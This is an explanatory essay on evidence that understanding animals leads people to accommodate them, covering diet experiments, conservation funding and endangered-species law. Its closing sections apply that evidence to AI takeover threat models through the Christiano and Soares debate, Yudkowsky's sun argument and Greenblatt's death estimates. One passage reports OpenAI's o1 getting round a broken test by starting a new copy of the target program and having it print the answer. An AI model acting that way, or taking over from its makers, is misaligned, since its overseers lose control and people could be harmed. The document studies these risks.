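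These effects were all small, and since nobody can randomly assign people to love meat, some other trait might explain them. Not all the participants were avoiding the facts, since on average they were more interested in intelligent animals than unintelligent ones, pigs included.

Even people who read the information may remember it unevenly. In *Are We Smart Enough to Remember How Smart Animals Are?*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023) ran nine memory experiments with 3,162 people. In the first, meat-eaters read 32 statements about dogs or pigs, half suggesting that the animal has a mind and half suggesting that it lacks one. Across the first few experiments, meat-eaters tended to remember more of the evidence for a mind than against it when the animal was a pet, but not when it was farmed for food. Vegetarians and vegans remembered more of the evidence for a mind with both kinds of animal.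 This differs a little from denial, because meat-eaters' memory was roughly balanced for pigs and biased towards evidence of a mind for dogs. A week later, both meat-eaters' and vegetarians' memories had shifted towards the evidence against a mind.

### Why bother to deny it?

Someone indifferent to cows could accept that a cow feels fear, eat the beef and feel fine. If people about to eat roast beef do lower their opinion of cows' minds to feel better, they must care about cows at least a little. The experiments therefore suggest that many people have some concern for farm animals but keep it from changing their habits.

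The results suggest that learning about animals does less than it could because people have ways of weakening its effect. A mind without those habits might act on its concern more consistently, but learning about people would not have this effect on a mind that had no concern for them.

The experiments also share several limits. Most of the participants were Australian students or people in Britain and the United States who answered online questionnaires for small payments, and some of the groups had fewer than 30 members. Results might differ in cultures that rarely eat meat, or that eat dogs. The facts were mostly about intelligence or mental capacities in general rather than what an animal wants. Nearly all the answers were opinions, and a person who scores pigs at 53 instead of 44 might still buy the same amount of ham.

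### Information and what people eat

Researchers have tried to get people to eat less meat with leaflets, films, lectures, cafeteria signs and other methods. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) combined the results of the more rigorous experiments. They included only randomised trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began, and that had at least 25 people in each group or at least ten clusters, such as school classes, in total. That left 41 studies of 112 interventions, with about 87,000 participants.

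The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range of 0.02 to 0.12. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If it were 100 grams of meat a day, the average intervention would have reduced a person's consumption by 7 grams. Appeals to the environment (0.09) and health (0.08) had slightly larger effects, and appeals to animal welfare had a smaller one (0.03). Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When the researchers corrected for this, the overall average fell to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

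Earlier reviews had reached more hopeful conclusions. Green and colleagues looked at the ten largest effects in one of them and found that nine were changes in attitudes or intentions and the tenth came from a study that wasn't randomised. People seem to change their stated attitudes and intentions more readily than their diets. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that narrowly missed their standards, the average effect rose to 0.20.

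Trials that asked people to cut down only on red and processed meat had a larger effect (0.25), but they didn't measure whether people ate more chicken and fish instead. If people did, more animals may have died, because it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of this work. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praised the open data but thought major problems undermined the work, including the exclusion of small studies and much guesswork in calculating the effects. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (2025) called the statistical analysis strong but criticised the search for studies, which relied on earlier reviews and Google Scholar instead of the usual databases.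 These criticisms are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they don't suggest that the researchers missed a large effect.

The small effect of appeals to animal welfare counts against the view that people who understand animals' goals will accommodate them, but not decisively. Many participants probably already knew something about factory farms, so a leaflet may have taught them little. Some may have been moved but found it hard to change what their family cooks.

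One trial suggests how much the difficulty matters. *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)* describes an experiment with 115 British volunteers who regularly ate meat, averaging about 130 grams a day. Half received free meat substitutes for four weeks, along with recipes, success stories and information about the benefits of eating less meat. After four weeks, they were eating 63 grams less meat a day than the others. A month after the free food stopped, the difference was still 39 grams. The trial can't separate the effect of the food from that of the information, and people who volunteer for such a trial may be unusually willing to change. But the effect was far larger than information alone usually produces, as the neutral-tool hypothesis would predict when sparing animals becomes cheaper and easier.

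### Ethicists and their students

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested whether moral reasoning about animals changes how people behave by comparing professional ethicists with other professors in an American survey published in 2014. About 60 percent of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other subjects. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not significantly different from the share in the other groups. Over several studies, ethicists were also no better than other professors at giving to charity, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers or returning library books.

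Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better than other professors on most issues. The exception was meat, where they held stricter views and also reported eating less of it. So the best-known evidence that ethicists don't act on their views about animals failed to replicate. Both surveys relied on what professors said about themselves, and people who already care about animals may be more likely to study ethics.

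Schwitzgebel then joined Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, the philosopher who compared reasoning to an escalator, to test whether an ethics class changes what students eat. Singer and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel, based on his work on ethicists, expected no detectable change.

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering on factory farms, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could also watch a short film with scenes from farms. The other group did the same kind of work on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants and shops for 495 of the students.

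Before the class, 52 percent of purchases of at least $4.99 in each group contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 percent for the students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 percent for the others. Of the students who had discussed meat, 43 percent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. However, the groups did not differ when the researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Only 10 percent of those who used the vouchers in each group chose a meal without meat or fish.

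All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and the film might have mattered more than the argument. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore ran the class again with teaching assistants who had various diets, and showed the film to only about half of the students (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 2023). Among students who took the class, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 percent, while it stayed the same among those who had not. The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions, though it may have increased the class's effect on what they bought. This time the researchers had receipts from only 113 of the students who took the class, and compared them with students on other courses instead of assigning people at random. The pandemic prevented them from checking whether the change lasted.

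Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave economics students at Occidental College in Los Angeles a talk of about 55 minutes on how meat affects the climate and people's health, then tracked their meals for three years. The share of meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, but in 2020 the team's first report showed it drifting back to around its old level by the end of the year. In 2023, with all three years of data, the team reported a reduction compared with the control group that showed no sign of reversing. But the talk gave students reasons to eat less meat for their own sake and for other people's, so the results are weak evidence about concern for animals.

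The Riverside classes are probably the best experimental evidence in this area that teaching people about animals can lead to accommodation. The students paid for their own meals, and the number of larger meat purchases fell by about an eighth in the first study. But the classes taught them a moral argument along with some facts about farms, and they discussed it with other people, as Singer's escalator requires. The argument also started from a premise most of them presumably already accepted, that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure.

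## How much money and land people give up for animals

People can express sympathy for animals without giving anything up, so the money and land they give up are better evidence of how far they accommodate animals. Economists have estimated both for the whole world, but the estimates depend heavily on which spending counts as being for animals.

### Shares of world output

The broadest recent count is UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026). UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, estimates that the world spent $220 billion in 2023 on "nature-based solutions", which means protecting, restoring or sustainably using ecosystems in ways that also benefit people. Governments paid about nine tenths of this. Meeting international targets would take $571 billion a year by 2030, which ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, a summary by one of UNEP's partners, equates to 0.5 percent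 of world output in 2024. That implies a world output of about $114 trillion, so the share people spend now is roughly

$220 billion ÷ $114 trillion = 0.19 percent

or $1.90 of every $1,000 the world produces.

Much of this money has little to do with animals. It includes $66 billion for sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and about $30 billion for treating wastewater and reducing pollution. Governments spent $82 billion on biodiversity and landscapes, but that money also pays for things people want, such as clean water and places to walk. UNEP's figures are rough, because UNEP assumes the same fraction of each type of budget helps nature in every country.

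Americans gave about $21.6 billion to environmental and animal organisations in 2024, less than 4 percent of all their charitable giving. Most donations for animals go to cat and dog shelters. Worldwide, charities for farm animals receive perhaps $300 million a year. Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their own pets.

| What is counted | Billions of dollars a year | Share of world output |
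|---|---|---|
| Nature-based solutions, worldwide | 220 | 0.19% |
| Americans' spending on pets | 150 | 0.13% |
| Government spending on biodiversity and landscapes, worldwide | 82 | 0.07% |
| Americans' gifts to environmental and animal charities | 21.6 | 0.02% |
| Gifts to help farm animals, worldwide | about 0.3 | 0.0003% |

A government indifferent to animals might still spend much of the money in the first row, because mangroves protect coasts from storms and forests keep rivers clean. Spending to save a rare species shows that people value the species (σ in the earlier model), but not necessarily that they care what any one animal wants. Donations for farm animals are the best evidence of concern for individual animals, because donors get little in return. These donations are about three millionths of world output, some 700 times less than the broadest count but far more than the trillionth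 that Christiano and Soares argued over.

People spend much more on pets, but they get company in return, and most pet food contains other animals. The table also leaves out things people give up without a recorded payment, such as the meat a vegetarian doesn't eat or the extra money shoppers pay for cage-free eggs.

Rich countries gave poorer ones $18.9 billion specifically for biodiversity in 2024, up from $8.2 billion in 2019, according to The Nature Conservancy's *Finance for nature is rising. Now it must scale* (2026). But support for protected and conserved areas fell from more than $1.2 billion in 2023 to $1 billion in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *Nature funding falls for second year, putting global conservation bargain under strain*.

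### Land and sea

People appear far more generous with land. In 2024 the UN counted 17.6 percent of the world's land and inland waters, and 8.4 percent of the sea, as protected or conserved. Governments have agreed to raise both figures to 30 percent by 2030.

How much people give up by protecting land depends on what else they could have done with it. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff compared protected areas in 147 countries in 2009 and found that most countries had put them on land that was higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than average. Much of that land would probably not have been farmed anyway. Many protected areas also allow some farming, logging or fishing, and only about 3 percent of the sea has strong protection.

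A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Farms cover about 48 million square kilometres and, with forestry and fishing, produce about 4 percent of world output. Protected land covers about 23 million square kilometres. If it could produce as much per hectare as the average farm, leaving it alone would sacrifice

(23 ÷ 48) × 4 percent = 1.9 percent of world output

If the land could produce only a tenth as much, the sacrifice would be 0.19 percent, the same as UNEP's broadest count of spending. Nobody knows the right fraction, but the land may well be worth more than all the money people spend on nature. Much of the land, like much of the money, serves people as well as animals.

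### How a generous share can still be a loss

The share of wealth people give up for animals measures their generosity, but the animals can still end up worse off. Suppose farmers arrive on 100 hectares where wild animals live, take 80, leave 20 as a reserve, and spend a tenth of their profits guarding it. The farmers have given up a far larger share of land and income than people give up for animals today, but the animals have lost 80 percent of their land.

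UNEP also estimates that $7.3 trillion went to activities that harm nature in 2023, about 33 times as much as went to nature-based solutions. Of this, $2.4 trillion was government subsidies, the largest of them for fossil fuels, and $4.9 trillion was private investment. The comparison partly exaggerates the harm, because UNEP includes loans and investments in industries that tend to put heavy pressure on nature, even when the company involved limits its damage. But it also understates the harm, because it leaves out effects through supply chains, including much of the damage done to produce food.

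The weight of the world's mammals gives a more direct measure of how animals have fared. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. According to the Weizmann Institute, where the study's lead researcher works, wild mammals on land and at sea now weigh about 60 million tonnes. People and domestic mammals weigh about 1.1 billion. The wild share has therefore fallen from about half to

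60 ÷ (60 + 1,100) = 5 percent

Most conservation laws, nearly all national parks and most of modern zoology date from the same period. The human population also grew more than sixfold in that time, so the timing doesn't show that zoology harmed animals. Much of the loss is also far older. Our World in Data estimates that wild mammals have declined by roughly 85 percent over the last 100,000 years, and links the decline particularly to people's spread across the planet.

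The total weight of a group of animals is a poor guide to how well they live. Domestic mammals together weigh about five times as much as they did in 1850 because people wanted more meat and milk, and many live in the conditions criticised in the hen and pig experiments. Among wild land mammals, the white-tailed deer has the greatest total weight, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*. Wild boar are also common, partly because people removed the wolves that ate them. Both species have done well around people, though people gave up little for them.

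### Who gets the money

American law bars the government from considering economic costs when it decides whether a species is endangered. Officials are supposed to use a priority index to decide how much to spend on each species (University of Texas, 2014). The index ranks species by how threatened they are, how likely they are to recover and how genetically distinct they are, and it breaks ties in favor of species that conflict with development.

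The economists Metrick and Weitzman tested what predicted the government's decisions about endangered species in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996). They compared "scientific" characteristics, such as how endangered a species was and whether it had close relatives, with "visceral" ones, such as its size and whether people considered it a higher form of life. The visceral characteristics mattered much more. When other characteristics were equal, more endangered species even tended to get less money. In a later paper, they noted that ten species, including the bald eagle and the grizzly bear, had received more than half of the spending that agencies could attribute to a particular species.

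Some of this spending reflects conflict rather than affection. The northern spotted owl was near the top of the list because protecting it meant fighting over valuable timber. But public taste seems to matter too. In a 1990s survey described by High Country News, the economist Donald Coursey asked Americans how important it was to save each of 247 animals. Bald eagles, whooping cranes and grizzly bears ranked highest, and rats, bats, beetles and mussels ranked lowest. Government spending followed a similar pattern. The government was spending nearly $5 million for each Florida panther it recovered.

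The bias extends beyond the United States. Guenard, Hughes and colleagues analysed nearly 15,000 projects around the world, worth about $2 billion over 25 years, in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (2025). About 83 percent of the money went to vertebrates. Of that money, 85 percent went to birds and mammals and 2.8 percent to amphibians, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*. Large mammals such as elephants and rhinoceroses make up a third of the mammals in the study but received 86 percent of the money for mammals.

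The University of Hong Kong's *Most conservation funds go to large vertebrates at expense of neglected species* reports that nearly 94 percent of the species scientists had identified as threatened got none of the funding in its sample, while 29 percent of the money went to species in the safest category, "least concern". The sample covers only a small part of world spending on nature. Projects for a single species received 53 percent of the funding, so the rest may have been spread more widely, and money for a forest can help many frogs even if no project is specifically for them.

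Biologists know that about two fifths of amphibian species are threatened, a higher share than for birds or mammals. Knowing how much danger frogs are in is different from knowing what they want, but it should guide anyone trying to prevent extinctions. Donors and governments, however, seem to start with the animals they like.

### The snail darter and the Tellico Dam

The law sometimes makes people choose between an unpopular animal and an expensive project. In 1973 the biologist David Etnier found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned company, was already building the Tellico Dam there. The fish needed clean, fast-flowing water over gravel, and the dam's reservoir would destroy its only known habitat at the time.

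The Endangered Species Act, passed the same year, bars government agencies from doing anything likely to wipe out a listed species and lets private citizens sue to enforce it. Hiram Hill, a law student who had written a paper about the fish, sued with his professor and others. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, although the dam was almost finished and had cost more than $100 million. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost".

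But later that year Congress created a committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the "God Squad", with the power to exempt a project even if a species might die out. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, mainly because even finishing the dam would cost more than it was worth. Supporters of the dam then attached an exemption to a spending bill, as Yale Scientific's *Little Fish Big Dam* (2025) recounts. President Carter signed the bill, and TVA flooded the valley that November.

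The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more that nobody had known about. The government took it off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025, Thomas Near of Yale and his colleagues concluded from its genes and anatomy that it had never been a separate species. "There is, technically, no snail darter", Near told the New York Times, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A Tiny Endangered Fish Delayed a Dam’s Construction in the 1970s*. Near's team classified the fish as an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which biologists had described in 1886.

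The Center for Biological Diversity (2025), a campaign group, says that Near had hesitated to publish and that the finding soon drew attention from politicians who want a weaker law. Legal Planet's *What is a species* (2025) points out that the Act can also protect a subspecies or a distinct population, so the court might have reached the same result. But the fish wanted fast water in 1978 whatever biologists called it, so the change in its classification matters only to people who were trying to save a species.

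Concern for the fish probably played little part in the case. Many of the dam's opponents wanted to save farms, a trout river and Cherokee sites. They could force TVA to stop because the law let them sue, and Congress could take that power away with a few lines in a spending bill.

### American law in 2026

The committee known as the God Squad met on 31 March 2026 for the first time since 1992, when it considered logging in the forests of the northern spotted owl (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilking*). This time it considered oil and gas production in the Gulf of Mexico, the only home of Rice's whale, of which perhaps 50 remain. The Trump administration had itself found that this production was likely to threaten the whale's survival. After meeting for about 15 minutes, the committee voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas production in the Gulf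 from endangered-species protections (The Lens, 2026, *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*).

The exemption covers the section of the Act that had stopped Tellico, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had invoked national security during the war with Iran. Under the Act, the committee must grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds that national security requires it, so the members did not have to weigh the whale against the oil. Government biologists later insisted that other federal rules still protect the Gulf's endangered species (Stevenson, *What ‘God Squad’ exemption?*, 2026).

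A second change affects private landowners. The Act forbids anyone to "take" a listed animal, which includes harming it. For decades, "harm" included destroying habitat in a way that killed or injured animals, for example by leaving them nowhere to breed or feed. The Supreme Court upheld this definition in 1995. In July 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that the government was scrapping it, which the Department said would end years of federal overreach. The change took effect on 14 September. Opponents have sued, but the courts had not settled the main challenges by the end of October, according to *ESA Take Rule Narrows Wildlife Protection* (Jones, 2026).

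Killing or injuring a listed animal directly is still illegal, according to the National Law Review. Most landowners give up little by not shooting a woodpecker, but leaving its trees standing can cost them a great deal. The government kept the cheaper protection and removed much of the more expensive one, although biologists had not found that animals need their habitat any less.

### Bats beside a British railway

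HS2, a high-speed railway being built between London and Birmingham, passes Sheephouse Wood in Buckinghamshire, home to the most northerly known colony of the rare Bechstein's bat. To keep bats away from the trains, HS2 Ltd, the government-owned company building the line, is covering the track beside the wood with a curved structure about a kilometre long and up to ten metres high, according to the company's *Sheephouse Wood bat protection structure*.

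In November 2024 the company's chairman, Jon Thompson, told a rail conference that this "shed" had cost more than £100 million and that there was no evidence that high-speed trains interfere with bats, The Herald reported. He blamed Natural England, the government's nature adviser. Harmar (2024), in *Natural England's role in High Speed 2*, replied that the agency had not required this structure or any other, or advised on its design or cost.

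The law required HS2 Ltd to protect the bats but left it to choose how. CIEEM's *HS2’s Bat Mitigation Structure*, an ecologist's defence of the project, says that moving the line would have damaged other habitats and that a bored tunnel would have cost more. Some of the expense was for trains rather than bats, because the structure also had to cover two tracks for another railway, which HS2 Ltd says doubled its size.

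Estimates of the bat tunnel's cost vary. Stotles' *The Sheephouse Wood HS2 Bat Tunnel. A £216m Story* (2026) describes a rise from £40 million to £216 million. Shanmugalingam and Wild (2025), the heads of the transport department and HS2 Ltd, wrote to a parliamentary committee in July to clarify the cost. They gave a figure of £168 million before inflation for the section of line around the tunnel, but the department could not identify an exact price for the tunnel itself, according to Building Design.

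Press reports put the colony at about 300 Bechstein's bats. If the whole £168 million were for them, it would come to £560,000 per bat, which would be one of the most generous accommodations of any animal on record. But this doesn't mean that anyone valued a bat that highly. Nobody had asked the public or ministers to approve that price. The law required protection without limiting the cost, and HS2 Ltd had to comply to build the railway.

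The bat structure is still being built, but the Planning and Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2025, has since changed the rules. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, had cited the structure as an example of what was wrong with British planning. Where Natural England has drawn up a plan for a protected species or habitat, a developer can now pay into a fund instead of dealing with the animals on its own site. Natural England spends the money on conservation, sometimes elsewhere, and the expected benefits must clearly outweigh the harm. Until such a plan exists, the old rules still apply.

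This may help more bats per pound spent, as supporters of the law argued. It also shifts the law's aim from protecting individual bats (λ in the earlier model) towards protecting the species (σ). A better wood 30 miles away can improve the species' prospects without helping a bat that lives in a wood next to the railway.

### Moving anthills in Germany

In Hawking's example, an engineer floods an anthill because it happens to be in the way. German federal law generally forbids people to damage the nests of red wood ants, which build large mounds of pine needles in forests. A developer who finds a nest on a building site has to ask the local conservation authority for permission to move it, and normally pays for the work.

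Trained volunteers, many of them from a national ant protection society, do much of the moving. They prefer to work in spring, when the ants gather near the surface of the mound to warm themselves and the queens are easier to find. They dig out the nest, including the part below ground, and carry it in sacks or barrels to a sunny forest edge with suitable trees. They leave sugar for the ants to eat while rebuilding, and return to the old site over the next few days to collect any ants they missed. Some colonies die out or move away, and few researchers have followed them long enough to say how many last.

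The villagers of Saint-Julien also offered insects a new home, but they chose land without knowing what weevils need. The German volunteers can choose a better site because they understand ants. That understanding makes the accommodation possible, but people attempt it because of the volunteers' interest in ants and the law's requirements. The law arose partly because foresters valued wood ants for eating insects that damage trees.

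A developer who has to move a protected ants' nest gives up very little, because the move usually costs much less than the building and the project goes ahead afterwards. The ants can't object, so their protection depends on officials who can withhold permission and courts that can impose fines. It also depends on the species. Common black garden ants have no special protection, so a builder who finds their nest on the site can usually start digging without moving it first.

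## What one species can show about minds in general

Humans poisoned the rats, moved the ants' nests and built a tunnel to keep bats away from trains, so all of these cases come from one species. A superintelligence would be a different kind of mind, produced in a different way. Even if humans had always treated animals kindly, they would be only one example of how powerful minds behave. In 2023 Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about how much can be learned from the human example. Christiano had helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

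### The case for slight kindness

Christiano asked whether an AI would show people slight kindness, which means giving a tiny share of one's resources, such as a millionth or a trillionth, to what weaker beings want. He argued that people kill cows to get something they value but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain, and that they care a little about what actual cows want. He thought people would give well over a millionth of their resources to the wishes of whatever weak creatures exist. Gifts to help farm animals alone come to about three millionths of world output, which supports his estimate.

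To Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to think an AI was about 90 percent likely to give less than a trillionth. He found that hard to justify when the one highly intelligent species anyone has seen gives at least a million times more.

Christiano thought that if an AI's wants are as numerous and unrelated as people's, one of them could easily concern weaker beings. Evolution or training would also put little pressure on an AI to lose a want that uses so few resources. If an AI gave away a trillionth of everything it had each time it doubled in size, after a thousand doublings it would be only about a billionth smaller than a rival that gave nothing.

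The human figure is an average over billions of people, though. Three millionths could come from one person in a thousand giving 0.3 percent of their income while everyone else gave nothing. In that case, a superintelligence that resembled one randomly chosen person might lack even slight kindness, judging by what people spend now. Someone who owned the whole world's output might be more generous.

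One objection is that people single out kindness after the fact, only because they happen to have it. Christiano agreed that this would be a mistake with art, since people's liking for art is no reason to expect an AI to like it. But he thought people had not chosen the question of kindness to suit themselves, because any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, however kind the species itself was.

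Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as needing to trade favours and living among allies. Christiano took him to mean that aliens might have a 5 percent chance of being nice and AI almost none. Christiano drew nearly the opposite lesson. If ten separate accidents each made people a little kinder, other minds would probably have accidents of their own, and the combined effect of many small causes tends to vary less than the effect of one large cause. Developers already train AI to please people and to imitate human writing, and either could be such a cause.

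One of Yudkowsky's accidents is relevant to whether understanding leads to concern. Soares had suggested in an earlier essay that people may predict one another using the same mental machinery they use for themselves, so that imagining someone's pain is a little painful. An AI might predict people just as well by different means, without anything corresponding to pain. If Soares is right, understanding could raise concern in humans, as Batson's experiments suggest, but not in an AI.

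### The objection Christiano took most seriously

Evolution shaped human feelings when people were not very capable. If selection had stayed as strong once people were clever enough to see when kindness didn't benefit them, it might eventually have made them less kind. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more capable.

Christiano thought this argument worked only if kindness put an AI at a disadvantage during training. He accepted that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would stop being kind. Spending a trillionth of its resources on kindness would probably set an AI back too little to matter. Stopping in the middle of a task to help someone could set it back much more, and a training process that rewards only the finished task would discourage such help.

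Christiano still thought an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, though in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) he put the chance nearer 50 percent than 99. He thought people might die in fighting during the takeover, or because AIs that cared a little about them failed to agree among themselves to spare them. He didn't consider complete indifference the main reason to expect deaths.

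Christiano has since become more alarmed about how soon a takeover could come. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In a lecture in Toronto that November, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that even if they survived, they would lose control of their future. In an interview, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

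### Many ways to care

Soares accepted that people might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving them what they want in exactly the right way. He doubted that an AI would do it in exactly the right way. For example, it might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive their own. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences and have to decide whether to let the baby grow up and lose those preferences.

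Soares also doubted that humans are slightly kind in the sense Christiano needed. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become wiser creatures that understood friendship. He thought people who met a young alien civilisation would be tempted in the same way, and would teach the aliens human values instead of giving them what they asked for. The low price of giving the weaker party what it wants doesn't protect it, because the stronger party may always see a better use for the same money.

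Christiano answered that most people who want to help someone ask what that person wants, and try something else if the person hates the proposed help. He imagined weak creatures waiting for humans to arrive. One hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, and another insists that whatever the humans do to their society will be as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second creature was wrong about people. Soares replied that the harm might come gradually, with the creatures agreeing to every step and ending up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

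After the exchange, Soares said he thought it somewhat more likely that an AI with goals nobody intended would keep people alive and warp them to suit itself, and that the argument might justify a chance of at least one in a thousand. Christiano reasoned that, after seeing kindness once, one might start at about 50 percent. He thought arguments about the peculiarities of human history could perhaps reduce that to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent.

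Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also suggested that even if an AI began with something like kindness, it might stop finding the idea coherent as it thought harder. People once took care not to offend the spirits they believed made their crops grow. Their descendants stopped because they no longer thought "spirit" described anything real, not because they had become cruel. A superintelligence might likewise conclude that "what humans want" was a confused idea.

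The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes good kinds of care from bad ones. He describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own, which includes respecting boundaries. He thinks a person who woke up among peaceful aliens that spent everything they had on paperclips should probably leave them mostly alone, even though the resources could have made something better. By contrast, an agent that wanted only to maximise happiness might replace people with whatever produced happiness most efficiently.

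This is a weakness in the model of cost and concern, because even an agent that cared a great deal about people could raise their welfare by changing them, much as breeders produced calmer hens. People would keep living as they choose only if a superintelligence cared about their choices as well as how well they felt.

### Pandas, earwigs and screwworms

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the comparison with conservation in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't expect an AI to want to preserve nature, but they argue that even one that did might not protect humans, because it might protect the parts of nature that appealed to its other values, as people do. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public attention.

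They also doubt that people with unlimited technology would leave nature as it is. People who could redesign the screwworm might make it numb the wound first or lay its eggs in plants. An AI that disliked some human states of mind might similarly produce a new breed of humans without loneliness, or without music.

The evidence on animals mostly supports this account of people. Conservation money goes disproportionately to large mammals, and most members of Kaebnick's group would accept the extinction of the screwworm. But their reasons included the suffering the fly causes other animals. To accept the extinction of humanity, an AI would need some objection to human life, or at least a preference for a different version of it, and we can't infer from the screwworm how likely that is.

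*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes other ways an AI's slight kindness could go wrong. An AI might fulfil people's wishes for revenge along with their better ones, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, of how an AI can care about something close to human flourishing and still leave people with a terrible future.

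A long list of bad outcomes doesn't show that they are likely. A babysitter could misunderstand a child's needs in countless ways, but most babysitters look after children well enough. This is partly because they share so much with the child, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would not. Christiano thinks an AI trained on human behaviour might share enough. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people might survive but call extinction overwhelmingly more likely.

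### A little sunlight

Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would spare Earth even without being kind, because the rest of the Solar System has so much energy and matter that it would not need Earth. Yudkowsky answered them in a 2024 essay, republished by MIRI as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagined an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and asked what it would give up by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

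Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, d. Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of that light, so its share is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ ÷ 2.99 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 450 trillionths. For Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, the same share of a $170 billion fortune would be $77. Yudkowsky observed that Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich. He would have to want to.

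Readers pointed out that Arnault does give to charity. One suggested a closer comparison, in which Arnault takes over a person's small company and builds it into an empire, and the former owner asks to keep the $77 a year the company used to earn. A decent billionaire would probably agree. But Yudkowsky's narrower point, that wealth alone gives nobody a reason to part with even a tiny share of it, is correct and also follows from the model of cost and concern.

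The argument also assumes that some AI would want nearly all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky expects this because companies make more money from AIs that persist with hard problems, so an AI content with a few solar panels would soon be followed by more ambitious ones. OpenAI's o1 model showed this kind of persistence in a test where the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a way to start a new copy of the program and had it print the answer.

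Even slight kindness from an AI could be enough for people to survive. The Sun produces about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A trillionth of that is 48 kilowatts for each of 8 billion people, hundreds of times the 100 watts a human body runs on. An AI that gave people this much could keep them alive in shelters, but would not leave Earth its sunlight. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight Earth receives.

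### Estimates of how many people would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, supposed that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals differ from those their makers intended, had already taken over. He estimated that sparing people would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce what they could eventually control by less than a billionth.

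He thought it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. This includes bargains with other powerful beings, such as aliens, as well as concern for people. He put the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 percent, so

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

or a 70 percent chance that such a motive exists and is enough to prevent mass death from the expansion. After adding the risks of deliberate killing and of the takeover itself, he estimated that about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction.

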